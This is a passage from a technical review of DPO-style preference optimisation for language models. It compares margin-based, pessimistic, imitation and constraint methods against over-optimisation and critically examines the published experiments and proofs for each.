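A further test on film reviews separates the effect of a true margin from that of discounting close pairs. It removes the logarithm from the offset, which then equals the difference in quality and is always positive. ODPO still beat DPO, but it needed a KL divergence of around 1 to reach a gold reward of about 0.8, whereas the logarithmic version needed only 0.4. Raising α in the logarithmic version tended to increase reward and divergence.

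Amini and colleagues trained GPT-J 6B to summarise Reddit posts, using offsets based on human ratings on a seven-point scale. These ratings differ by whole numbers, so the offsets run from 0 to 1.79. At five sampling temperatures, GPT-4 preferred ODPO's summary to DPO's on 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 of 100 posts. The standard error is 5 points, so only the 62 differs clearly from an even split. Amini and colleagues did not report ranking accuracy.

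Few datasets record how strong each preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proposes collecting judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. The current reward gap on the pair with the weaker preference then becomes the margin for the pair with the stronger one.

### AMaPO and the pairs already learned

*AMaPO* sets its margin according to the model's own progress. It argues that fixed margins cause "overfitting", meaning large gradients on pairs that the model already orders correctly. It argues that DPO also causes "underfitting", meaning gradients too small to correct misranked pairs, because DPO's target lead can be negative.

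The proposed loss is SimPO's with a margin that changes for each pair and batch.

1. Compute the mean m and standard deviation d of the score gaps in the batch.
2. For a pair with gap r, compute g = m · (m − r)/d, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
3. Set the margin to β · e^g if g is positive and to zero otherwise.

The table applies this rule at β = 3, the value chosen for the Llama models, to an invented batch in which m and d are both 1.

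| Score gap r | AMaPO's margin | Gradient weight | Weight with a fixed margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

When the average gap in a batch is positive, the rule gives the margin almost entirely to pairs whose gap is below that average. A pair with a gap of 0.9 is in the right order but receives nearly the same push as a misranked one, which does not match the stated aim of leaving learned pairs alone. If the average gap is negative, as it may be early in training, the rule reverses, so pairs above the average get the margin and the worst-ranked pairs get none.

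AMaPO's experiments follow SimPO's four setups. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between answers, AMaPO's average ranking accuracy was 55.5% to 58.6%, 0.6 to 1.7 points above SimPO and 2.3 to 4.0 points above DPO. On the hardest pairs, where the better answer has the worse style, AMaPO scored 16% to 25%, and no other method scored above 26%.

The paper also measures accuracy on four kinds of UltraFeedback pairs, which combine familiar or new prompts with answers from familiar or new models. AMaPO beat SimPO in 12 of the 16 comparisons, with differences from −0.8 to +7.5 points. DPO was as much as 28 points behind AMaPO, but this measure uses the trained model's own likelihoods. SimPO and AMaPO optimise these directly, while DPO optimises them relative to a reference model, so part of DPO's deficit probably comes from the reference model rather than its margin.

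These figures are poor evidence about overfitting because the three sets with new prompts or new models have easier pairs. In those sets, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. SimPO's accuracy on Llama Base was 78% on familiar prompts and answer models but 91% on new prompts. Comparisons between methods on the same set are still fair.

AMaPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 1.4 to 4.4 points higher than SimPO's. Without the length correction, the difference was only −0.2 to +1.1 points. On a set of competition maths problems, AMaPO scored slightly below SimPO in all four setups.

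In other results from the paper, higher ranking accuracy did not always come with better answers. On Mistral Base, α-DPO, another method with an adaptive margin, beat SimPO by 1.9 points on RM-Bench but trailed it by 4.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. On Llama Instruct, α-DPO had lower ranking accuracy than SimPO but a higher win rate. In AMaPO on Llama Base, however, both measures rose and then fell as β increased, with the best results near β = 3. Because β also multiplies AMaPO's margin, changing β changed the margin too.

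The tests of AMaPO's components give mixed support to the overfitting account. Removing the zero margin for well-ranked pairs lowered the win rate on Llama Base from 26.3% to 22.3%. On Llama Instruct, the same change raised the win rate from 46.1% to 48.6%, the highest of any variant. However, it also lowered the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, from 7.2 to 6.7 out of 10.

### Rescaling by a reward model

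Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, also wants more training effort on close pairs but uses a separate reward model to find them. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the same preference pairs. If h is that model's score gap in favour of the recorded preference, MADPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

w = σ(c · h)/σ(h)

The factor c is above 1 for small gaps and below 1 for large ones. If the reward model strongly contradicts the label, the weight w is set to 1 to keep it from growing too large. With accurate rewards, the ideal DPO score gap on a close pair is c · h. For example, if h is 0.5 and c is 3, the ideal gap is 1.5, which turns a 62% preference into an 82% one.

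Contrary to another of Rho's claims, the loss does not shrink the target on easy pairs by the factor c. An easy pair whose label goes the other way keeps a weight of 1, and setting the slope of the average loss to zero then gives a target of log(σ(c · h)/σ(−h)). For h = 8 and c = 0.5, the target is 7.98, whereas shrinking it by c would give 4. No choice of c lowers the target by more than log 2, about 0.69.

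When each pair has only one label, the weight also reduces the influence of doubtful labels. At c = 3, a pair has a weight of 1.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.5 higher than the rejected one, and 0.48 if it scores it 0.5 lower. Some of MADPO's benefit may therefore come from giving doubtful labels less weight, which has little to do with margins.

Rho trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 97,712 pairs of Reddit summaries and tested it on 1,000 held-out posts. Gemini 3 Flash compared each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if the same summary won both times. Across five sampling temperatures, MADPO's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 31 to 35 percentage points against DPO, 65 to 68 against IPO, and 2 to 11 against β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch. The standard error is at most about 3 points, so the smallest lead over β-DPO is uncertain.

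Nearly all the improvement came from strengthening close pairs. That component alone had a net win rate of 80% to 83% against the model before preference training, compared with 48% to 52% for the component that weakens easy pairs and 42% to 45% for DPO. Weakening easy pairs would be expected to have such a small effect if the target on those pairs hardly changes. The paper does not report ranking accuracy for Rho's main experiments, and it acknowledges that they cover one model family and one task.

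### The experiments in *Mind the Gap*

Mohri and Zhong measure ranking accuracy most directly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Argilla DPO-Mix-7k. They used DPO, SimPO and SA-DPO, whose margin grows with the difference in meaning between the answers. They split the test pairs at the median of this difference into "distinct" and "ambiguous" halves. The hard subset contains the 20% most ambiguous pairs. They averaged each result over five runs.

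| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, distinct | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| UltraFeedback, ambiguous | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| UltraFeedback, hard subset | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| Argilla, distinct | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| Argilla, ambiguous | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.746 |

Outside the hard subset, the standard deviations across runs are 0.002 to 0.006, so SA-DPO's small lead over DPO is consistent. Its 11-point lead on the hard subset is harder to explain. SA-DPO sets almost no margin for answers this similar, so a larger margin on these pairs cannot be the reason for the improvement.

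With the hard subset excluded, plain DPO is the most accurate of the three methods on the remaining ambiguous pairs. If the hard subset is a fifth of all the test pairs, it makes up two fifths of the ambiguous half, and accuracy on the remaining ambiguous pairs works out at 80.0% for DPO, 77.0% for SimPO and 75.7% for SA-DPO. If it is only a fifth of the ambiguous half, the figures are 74.8%, 74.0% and 74.3%, and DPO's lead is within the noise.

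The baselines may not have been well tuned. SimPO and SA-DPO both ran at β = 1, half the lowest value that Meng and colleagues recommend for SimPO. The paper's list of settings omits β for plain DPO. If DPO ran at the common default of 0.1, the comparison mixes the effect of the margin with that of β.

Mohri and Zhong tested their ranking of losses on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data with a margin of 1. The final accuracy was 71.6% for the logistic loss, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. They do not specify whether they measured accuracy on training or held-out pairs, but the 99.7% is almost certainly training accuracy. Disagreement among raters limits held-out accuracy, and if even 5% of the labels had unpredictable errors, it would be capped at about 95%. Training accuracy can be higher because a model can memorise the errors in its training pairs.

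If so, the experiment shows how quickly each loss fits its training data, including wrong labels. It also doesn't test the theory about models of limited capacity. The researchers restricted the fine-tuning to limit capacity, but the model still ordered 99.7% of the pairs correctly, so it evidently had enough. The cubic hinge's steepness is a simpler explanation for its lead. At a tie with a margin of 1, its slope is 12, compared with 0.73 for the logistic loss at β = 1.

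The synonym test used 100 pairs of nearly identical texts to show that adapting the margin prevents a model from learning differences that don't exist. Plain DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and a score gap of about 1.70, while SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and a gap of about 6.32. Mohri and Zhong interpret the lower loss as success and say that DPO stalled because it enforced a margin on identical pairs.

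But plain DPO has no margin, and the test did not include SimPO, which does. The gaps are also evidence for the opposite conclusion. If two texts mean the same, the ideal gap is near zero, where the plain logistic loss is 0.69. A gap of 1.70 implies that 85% of people prefer the first text, and a gap of 6.32 implies 99.8%, so SA-DPO produced the larger false difference.

The margin alone probably did not cause this. SA-DPO's loss and gap imply an average margin of about 0.5. If each gap grows in proportion to its gradient weight, adding a margin of 0.5 would raise the final gap from 1.70 to only about 2.05 in the same training time. Another setting, possibly β, probably differed between the runs.

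The only test of generated answers compared SA-DPO with plain DPO on Qwen, using 200 prompts. SA-DPO won 58.5% of the comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 65%, so it probably did better than chance, but its advantage could be very small. The test did not include SimPO, so it doesn't show whether an adaptive margin produces better answers than a fixed one.

The judge was PairRM, the learned preference model that Meng and colleagues used to label training data. Its judgements are a proxy for human preference, so SA-DPO could appear to improve answers when it had only made them more appealing to reward models. Human raters, or a different kind of judge, would provide a stronger test.

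### Replications and divergence

There is little independent evidence. Mohri and Zhong's runs support the claim that SimPO orders held-out pairs better than DPO, although the two methods differ in more than the margin. *AMaPO* adds less evidence than it seems to, because its AlpacaEval 2 figures for DPO and SimPO match those of Meng and colleagues to the decimal, which suggests the researchers copied them instead of repeating the runs. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the main experiments on AMaPO, MADPO or SA-DPO.

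Supporting a claim about over-optimisation requires a plot of gold reward against divergence from the reference model. Of these studies, only Amini and colleagues' includes one for different margins. Their plots show that ODPO can get more reward for a given KL, but not whether it delays a later decline in reward. With 10,000 pairs, the KL was about ten times as high as with 7,500, and the probability of positive sentiment approached its maximum of 1. Meng and colleagues measured KL and win rate at different values of β, but not of γ. The main results for AMaPO, MADPO and SA-DPO do not include divergence.

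The table compares each method with the baseline that comes closest to isolating the effect of its margin. A dash means the main experiments did not measure ranking accuracy.

| Method and baseline | Margin rule | Change in ranking accuracy | Change in answer quality | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO against SimPO with γ = 0 | same for every pair | rises with γ | +4.7 and +1.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
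| ODPO against DPO | logarithm of the difference in quality | — | preferred on 48% to 62% of summaries | GPT-4 |
| AMaPO against SimPO | large below the batch's average gap, zero above it | +0.6 to +1.7 points on RM-Bench | +1.4 to +4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MADPO against DPO | no explicit margin; reweights pairs by the reward model's gap | — | wins exceed losses by 31 to 35 points | Gemini 3 Flash |
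| SA-DPO against DPO | grows with the difference in meaning | +1.8 to +11.0 points | preferred on 58.5% of prompts | PairRM |

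## Should the margin be larger or smaller to limit over-optimisation?

Two lines of theory shift DPO's loss in opposite directions. Mohri and Zhong subtract a margin from the score gap u and minimise −log σ(u − γ), so the preferred answer needs a wider gap to reach the same loss. They want wide gaps because a wide gap with the right sign is far from a ranking error. Barla and colleagues instead add a positive number in PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization) and minimise −log σ(u + λ), so a narrower gap is enough. Their concern is that an estimate from few comparisons may be too confident.

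To see how much the shift matters, suppose that A and B are the only answers, the reference model gives each a probability of 50%, and β is 1. If a share η of raters prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel, which happens when η · σ(γ − u) = (1 − η) · σ(γ + u). A relief of λ = 1 is the same as γ = −1. The table gives the resulting gap, with the trained model's probability for A in brackets.

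| Share who prefer A | Plain DPO | Margin of 2 | Relief of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 (55%) | 0.79 (69%) | 0.14 (53%) |
| 70% | 0.85 (70%) | 2.31 (91%) | 0.58 (64%) |
| 90% | 2.20 (90%) | 4.08 (98%) | 1.57 (83%) |

All three losses rank A first in every row, so neither the margin nor the relief changes the ranking error. The losses differ in how far they move the model from the reference model. For the 70% preference, the KL divergence is 0.08 under plain DPO, 0.39 with the margin and 0.04 with the relief.

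### A margin acts like a smaller β

DPO turns a score gap u into a change of u/β in the preferred answer's log-probability lead. Widening the gap at a fixed β therefore has the same effect as keeping the gap and lowering β. In the 70% row, plain DPO would need a β of 0.37 to match the margin of 2, and a β of 1.45 to match the relief of 1. Lower values of β took models past the peak of the gold-reward curves described earlier, so at a fixed β a larger margin should cause over-optimisation sooner.

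The margin exaggerates weak preferences the most. It multiplies the gap by 3.9 in the 55% row and by 1.9 in the 90% row. For nearly even splits, the factor is (1 + e^γ)/2, which is 4.2 at a margin of 2 and 28 at a margin of 4. With a margin of 4, a 55% preference becomes a 92% probability. This is risky because small majorities often arise by chance. If opinion is evenly split and 20 people vote, one answer or the other gets at least 11 votes 82% of the time.

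Most datasets record only one label per pair, so no finite gap minimises any of the three losses on a pair considered alone. Vote shares still matter when the model treats many similar pairs alike, because their labels act as votes on a shared gap. On an isolated pair, the shift changes the speed of training. When the gap is zero, the gradient weight is 0.88 with the margin of 2, 0.50 without a shift and 0.27 with the relief of 1.

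A developer could cancel the extra movement by raising β. With a margin of 2 and a β of 2.73, the model again assigns A a probability of 70% for the 70% preference, but it assigns 57% for the 55% preference and 82% for the 90% preference. It therefore moves further than under plain DPO on doubtful pairs and less far on clear ones. Whether a larger margin increases divergence depends on how β is changed with it.

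Mohri and Zhong's hard margin requires a minimum score gap between every two answers, which conflicts more directly with the KL penalty. If the scores are DPO's log-probability ratios, the reference model gives every answer a score of zero, so it fails this requirement. For two answers that are equally likely under the reference model and a margin of γ = 2, any model that meets the requirement has a KL divergence of at least 0.33. Raising β would tighten their bound on ranking error just as well, and would also keep the model closer to the reference model. The soft margin in their practical loss doesn't set a minimum KL divergence.

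### Coverage by the data

Pessimistic methods rest on a theory of coverage, which asks how often the answers that a model would write appear in the data. The theory measures it with a concentrability coefficient:

C = the average of π(y)/π_data(y) over answers y written by the model π

Here π_data(y) is the probability of y under the process that produced the dataset. In the earlier three-answer example, the reference model supplied the pairs and wrote the overrated answer 1% of the time. In that case, C is about 2 for a model that always writes the best answer and 100 for one that always writes the overrated answer.

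If the reward estimate has a root-mean-square error of ε on answers from the data, its average error on a model's own answers is at most √C · ε, where C is the coefficient. In the three-answer example, ε is 0.6 and the overrated answer's C is 100, so the limit is 6. The actual error is also 6, since the answer's estimated reward is 4 and its true reward is −2.

A method has a single-policy concentrability guarantee if the number of comparisons it needs depends only on the C of the good model it is meant to match (in reinforcement learning, a language model is called a "policy"). An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest C of any model in the class, so the data must also cover answers that no sensible model would write. If the number of comparisons grows in proportion to C, the all-policy guarantee needs 50 times as many as the single-policy guarantee in the three-answer example.

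Pessimism's better guarantee follows from a short chain of inequalities. This holds if the method never overestimates a model's reward and picks the model with the highest estimate.

1. The chosen model's true reward is at least its estimated reward.
2. Its estimated reward is at least the good model's estimated reward.
3. The good model's estimated reward is its true reward minus the estimation error on the good model's answers.

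Errors on other answers do not affect which answer is chosen, because they can make a bad answer's estimate too low but cannot make it high enough for that answer to be chosen. Plain DPO lacks the first step, so a rare answer with an inflated estimate can be chosen.

### PEPO

PEPO gets its pessimism mainly from disagreement between several models. It works in three stages.

1. Split the preference pairs into L separate subsets of equal size.
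2. Train one model on each subset with the relieved loss, −log σ(u + λ). The models share a frozen network and differ only in small sets of added weights, which keeps memory use low.
3. Give each answer the lowest probability that any of the L models assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. (The full formula also includes a correction for each prompt and model.)

Suppose one model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Taking the lower value for each option gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. After rescaling these to sum to 1, C has a probability of 17%, compared with 30% if we had averaged the two models. A high probability from one model has little effect when the other model, trained on different comparisons, gives the same option a low probability.

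Rescaling directly is infeasible for whole texts because the sum runs over every possible answer, so PEPO uses rejection sampling instead. One model proposes an answer, and the algorithm accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any of the models gives that answer, divided by the proposing model's probability for it. If the second model in the example proposes C, the chance of acceptance is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The algorithm accepts 60% of all proposals in this example, and the rate falls as the models disagree more.

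In theory, λ depends on the number of votes. If A wins k of N votes against B, the formula for λ makes the model fit a share of k/(N + 2) instead of k/N. The fitted share is 69% for 70 wins in 100 votes, 58% for 7 wins in 10, and 33% for a single win in a single vote. This reduction disappears as the number of votes grows, whereas a fixed margin requires the same extra gap however many votes there are.

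Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's shortfall against any other model shrinks as √(C/N), where N is now the total number of comparisons and C depends on that other model. The proof requires no knowledge of how the data arose, but it covers only the tabular setting, where the prompts and answers form a finite list and the model learns about each answer separately. The theorem also requires a number of comparisons that grows with the square of the number of possible answers, so the theorem has no practical value for free text. With one prompt, 20 answers and a 5% chance of failure, it requires 32 models, whereas three models worked best in a simulation with 20 answers.

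The published proof is also incomplete where over-optimisation matters most. It sets the score difference for each pair of answers from that pair's votes alone. With three or more answers, these differences must add up (A minus C must equal A minus B plus B minus C), but differences set separately from votes generally do not. For pairs with no votes, the loss leaves the fitted preference arbitrary, according to the proof, yet a later step assumes a pessimistic value for it. If every model in the ensemble overrates the same unseen answer, taking the minimum still overrates it.

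### PEPO's experiments

For the large experiments, Barla and colleagues simplified the method by setting λ to a constant 0.1 and taking the minimum token by token instead of over whole answers. They trained Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Yi 34B on UltraFeedback. They then measured each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 against the same model before preference training, with Llama 3 70B as the judge.

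DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped significantly, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. PEPO's ensemble had two models for the 7B networks and three for Llama, and the method reportedly also performed well at 34B. Stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because later checkpoints had better win rates despite a higher validation loss.

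They also compared PEPO with two other pessimistic methods, χPO and DPO with supervised fine-tuning, both explained below. The table gives each method's win rate (%) at its best checkpoint.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts. But all the runs used a single random seed, so they don't measure variation between training runs.

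These results provide almost no evidence about the direction of the shift. At λ = 0.1, the gap for a 70% preference falls only from 0.85 to 0.81, and Barla and colleagues saw no substantial difference in performance when they varied λ. They regard the minimum over the ensemble as the main source of pessimism.

Taking the minimum over the ensemble may explain only part of PEPO's stability. Each of the L models is trained on 1/L of the data, so after the same number of passes it has made only 1/L as many updates as DPO. Some of the stability could come from this lighter training. Barla and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the models' average probability minus η times the standard deviation. Their theory requires η = √(L − 1), which is at least 1, but 0.1 worked better in practice. With η that small, the score is close to a plain average, which the comparisons don't include.

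Strict pessimism was also slow. The acceptance rate of full rejection sampling fell towards zero as training went on, and an AlpacaEval 2 run took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-level version.

### Penalising rare answers more heavily

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, blame the KL penalty itself. The KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it rises little when training makes very rare answers much more likely. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 10%, the KL divergence is only about 1.06, although C is about 10,000.

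χPO adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which equals C up to a constant and a scale factor. This is a small change to DPO in practice. Write z for π(y)/π₀(y), an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. DPO scores the answer as β log z, and χPO scores it as β(z + log z). Raising z from 1 to 100 therefore requires the score to rise by 4.6β in DPO and by about 104β in χPO. With rewards between 0 and R, the best model under DPO's penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to roughly e^(R/β), while the limit under χPO's penalty is of order 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.05, these expressions equal about 485 million and 21.

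This penalty suits the problem because it limits how much the reward is overestimated, however poorly the data cover the model's answers. In the proof, the reward error on those answers is at most √C · ε, which is never more than βC + ε²/(4β). Subtracting a penalty of βC therefore leaves an overestimate of at most ε²/(4β). With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the overestimate is at most 0.05.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50%. Two rare answers, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. A fourth answer has a reward of 0 and the remaining probability. With n = 1,000, there is a 13.5% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is good and may pick the wrong one, with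 the results shown in the table.

| β | DPO: safe answer | DPO: overrated answer | χPO: safe answer | χPO: overrated answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.1% | 56% | 0.1% |
| 0.145 | 94% | 3% | 87% | 0.2% |
| 0.072 | 50% | 50% | 99% | 0.4% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99% | 0.5% |

Halving β from 0.145 takes DPO from nearly its best result to a coin toss. χPO tolerates a much wider range of β, but it also fails when β is small enough, giving the overrated answer 25% probability at β = 0.001. Huang and colleagues overstate the example when they present it as one where no β gives DPO comparable results. At the best β for each method, the expected reward falls short of the safe answer's by 0.03 under DPO and 0.003 under χPO, so DPO does worse but not badly. Their proof that DPO fails at every β uses a more complicated example.

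A margin would change nothing in this example, because no pair in the data contains either rare answer.

The guarantee for χPO covers general classes of models, including neural networks, provided the class contains the best model under the new penalty and the scores are bounded. The bound on the shortfall includes a factor of e^(2R), about 400 at R = 3, so it is better for showing how the shortfall scales with data than for predicting its size. The best β also depends on the C of the model to be matched, and developers don't know that value.

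The most restrictive condition is that the reference model must have generated the answers in the dataset. χPO assumes an answer is well covered if the reference model gives it a high probability, and this assumption fails if another model generated the data. Barla and colleagues simulated such a case with three answers. The best answer made up 93% of the data but had a reference probability of only 0.025%. Its true coverage coefficient was 1.08, but χPO penalised it as if the coefficient were 4,000, and chose a worse answer. UltraFeedback's answers also come from many models, including GPT-4, and this mismatch may explain part of PEPO's lead over χPO.

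### Adding imitation to DPO

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, reach a different remedy by imagining an opponent.

1. For each candidate language model, the opponent picks a reward function that fits the comparisons well but gives that model's answers a low reward relative to those of a baseline.
2. The developer chooses the model that does best against its own opponent.
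3. Under certain conditions, the order of the two choices can be swapped without changing the result.
4. Substituting DPO's closed form then gives the DPO loss plus an imitation term, −ηβ · log π(y), averaged over answers y from the baseline, where η sets the opponent's strength.

The imitation term is the ordinary loss of supervised fine-tuning, usually applied to the preferred answers in the data, so developers can add it easily. DPO's loss does not determine how much probability goes to answers outside the data, as Liu and colleagues also point out. The imitation term limits that probability by rewarding the preferred answers directly. Unlike a margin or a different β, the imitation term changes the direction of the gradient on a pair as well as its size.

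This method requires less knowledge of the data than χPO does. The dataset must cover the baseline and the model to be matched, but its responses need not come from the reference model. In the theorem, β and η both shrink in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons, so the weight on imitation falls in proportion to 1/N and should be 100 times smaller with 100 times as much data.

The swap in step 3 is the weak point because it requires a convexity-like condition on the class of reward functions, which holds for linear models but probably not for a neural network of fixed size. Huang and colleagues prove that without convexity, DPO with imitation can lose its single-policy guarantee. The method can still help in practice, and Liu and colleagues report better results than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. Its low scores in PEPO's experiments are weak evidence against it, because Barla and colleagues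 imitated both preferred and rejected answers, while Liu and colleagues imitated only preferred ones.

### Holding a pair's probability in place

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *C-3DPO* that DPO's loss fixes only the ratio of two probabilities. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.02 and the other answer 0.01, β is 1, and the labels imply odds of 10 to 1. The loss is then lowest when the ratio is 20 to 1. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 give this ratio, but so do 0.001 and 0.00005, which make both answers far less likely than they were under the reference model.

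C-3DPO adds a second condition that determines both probabilities. One version keeps their sum at its reference value, which gives 0.0286 and 0.0014 here. The other keeps the sum of their logarithms at its reference value, which gives 0.063 and 0.003. At the optimum, either condition raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. A margin could not ensure this, because it only raises the required ratio, and two probabilities can meet that ratio while both approach zero.

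The method requires only the reference model's probabilities for the two answers, not knowledge of how the data arose, but it has no guarantee based on coverage. Keeping the sum constant prevents a pair from losing probability to other answers, but an overrated answer can still gain probability at the expense of answers outside the pair.

In practice, the condition is a soft penalty equal to a small weight times the square of the violation. At the weight of 0.0002 that Asadi and colleagues used on UltraFeedback, a fall of 5 in each answer's log-probability adds 0.02 to the loss, and a fall of 50 adds 2. The penalty therefore has little effect on moderate falls and acts mainly against collapse. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters trained with the logarithmic version did better than those trained with plain DPO, according to machine judges. The paper does not plot quality against divergence,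 so these results do not show whether the penalty delays over-optimisation.

Asadi and colleagues also found that raising the preferred answer's probability does not always give the best model. The best results usually came with higher probabilities for some answers that were not in the data. A method that prevented all such increases would block some improvement as well as over-optimisation.

### IPO has a margin and a cap

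Both sides can cite IPO, whose loss is (u − 1)² in the notation used here. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, describe it as a squared loss that incorporates a margin, and Mohri and Zhong place it among the squared losses they favour on theoretical grounds. A gap of 0.5 has the right sign but still incurs a loss, as it would with a margin. However, a gap of 1.5 incurs the same loss, and training pushes it down towards 1.

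On disputed pairs, the cap matters more than the margin. If a share η of raters prefers A, the average IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 2η − 1. For a 70% preference, that gap is 0.40, compared with 0.85 for plain DPO and 0.58 for DPO with a relief of 1. For a 90% preference, it is 0.80, compared with 2.20 for plain DPO. IPO at this target is therefore more conservative than PEPO's loss in the earlier table, even though IPO's formula seems to contain a margin.

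When all annotators prefer the same response, the logistic loss has no finite optimum, with or without a shift, and the gap can grow until the KL penalty has almost no effect. IPO's squared loss stops the gap at 1. Asadi and colleagues interpret this fixed target as an assumption about how reliable the labels are. On their scale the target is 1/2, which treats every label as a 62% preference. They argue that the squared loss is not essential, because the logistic loss also has a finite optimum when the labels are softened. For example, treating each label as 90% certain limits the gap to 2.2.

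The cap is the most likely reason IPO over-optimised less than DPO and SLiC. However, it applies only to the difference between the two answers in a pair, so it does not limit answers that appear in no pair. Barla and colleagues count IPO among the methods that can help with over-optimisation in practice but have not been proven to prevent it.

### Experiments that vary the shift

Few experiments vary the size of a margin while holding the rest of the method fixed. In the clearest one, SimPO's sweep, win rate rose and then fell as the margin grew. This supports a moderate margin over a large one, but without measurements of divergence, the decline could have causes other than over-optimisation. PEPO's test of λ found no clear effect in the opposite direction.

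A related test comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B with an existing method called DPO-Positive. That method subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(u − λ · max(0, log(π₀(preferred)/π(preferred))))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which acts as a margin that appears only when the preferred answer loses probability. At λ = 5, the margin is 3.5 for a preferred answer that has lost half its probability. This stopped the preferred answers from becoming less likely, but as λ increased, the models did worse than those trained with plain DPO. The penalty also changes the direction of the gradient, which a fixed margin does not, so the result does not apply directly to the margins of Mohri and Zhong.

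In the same experiments, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 first rose and then fell as training lowered the log-probability of the preferred answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore moved the penalty outside the sigmoid and applied it only after the preferred answer had lost more than a set amount of log-probability.

These experiments include no plot of gold reward against divergence for several fixed margins. Without one, when a larger margin lowers quality, we can't rule out that it only moved the model further along the same curve, which a larger β would undo.
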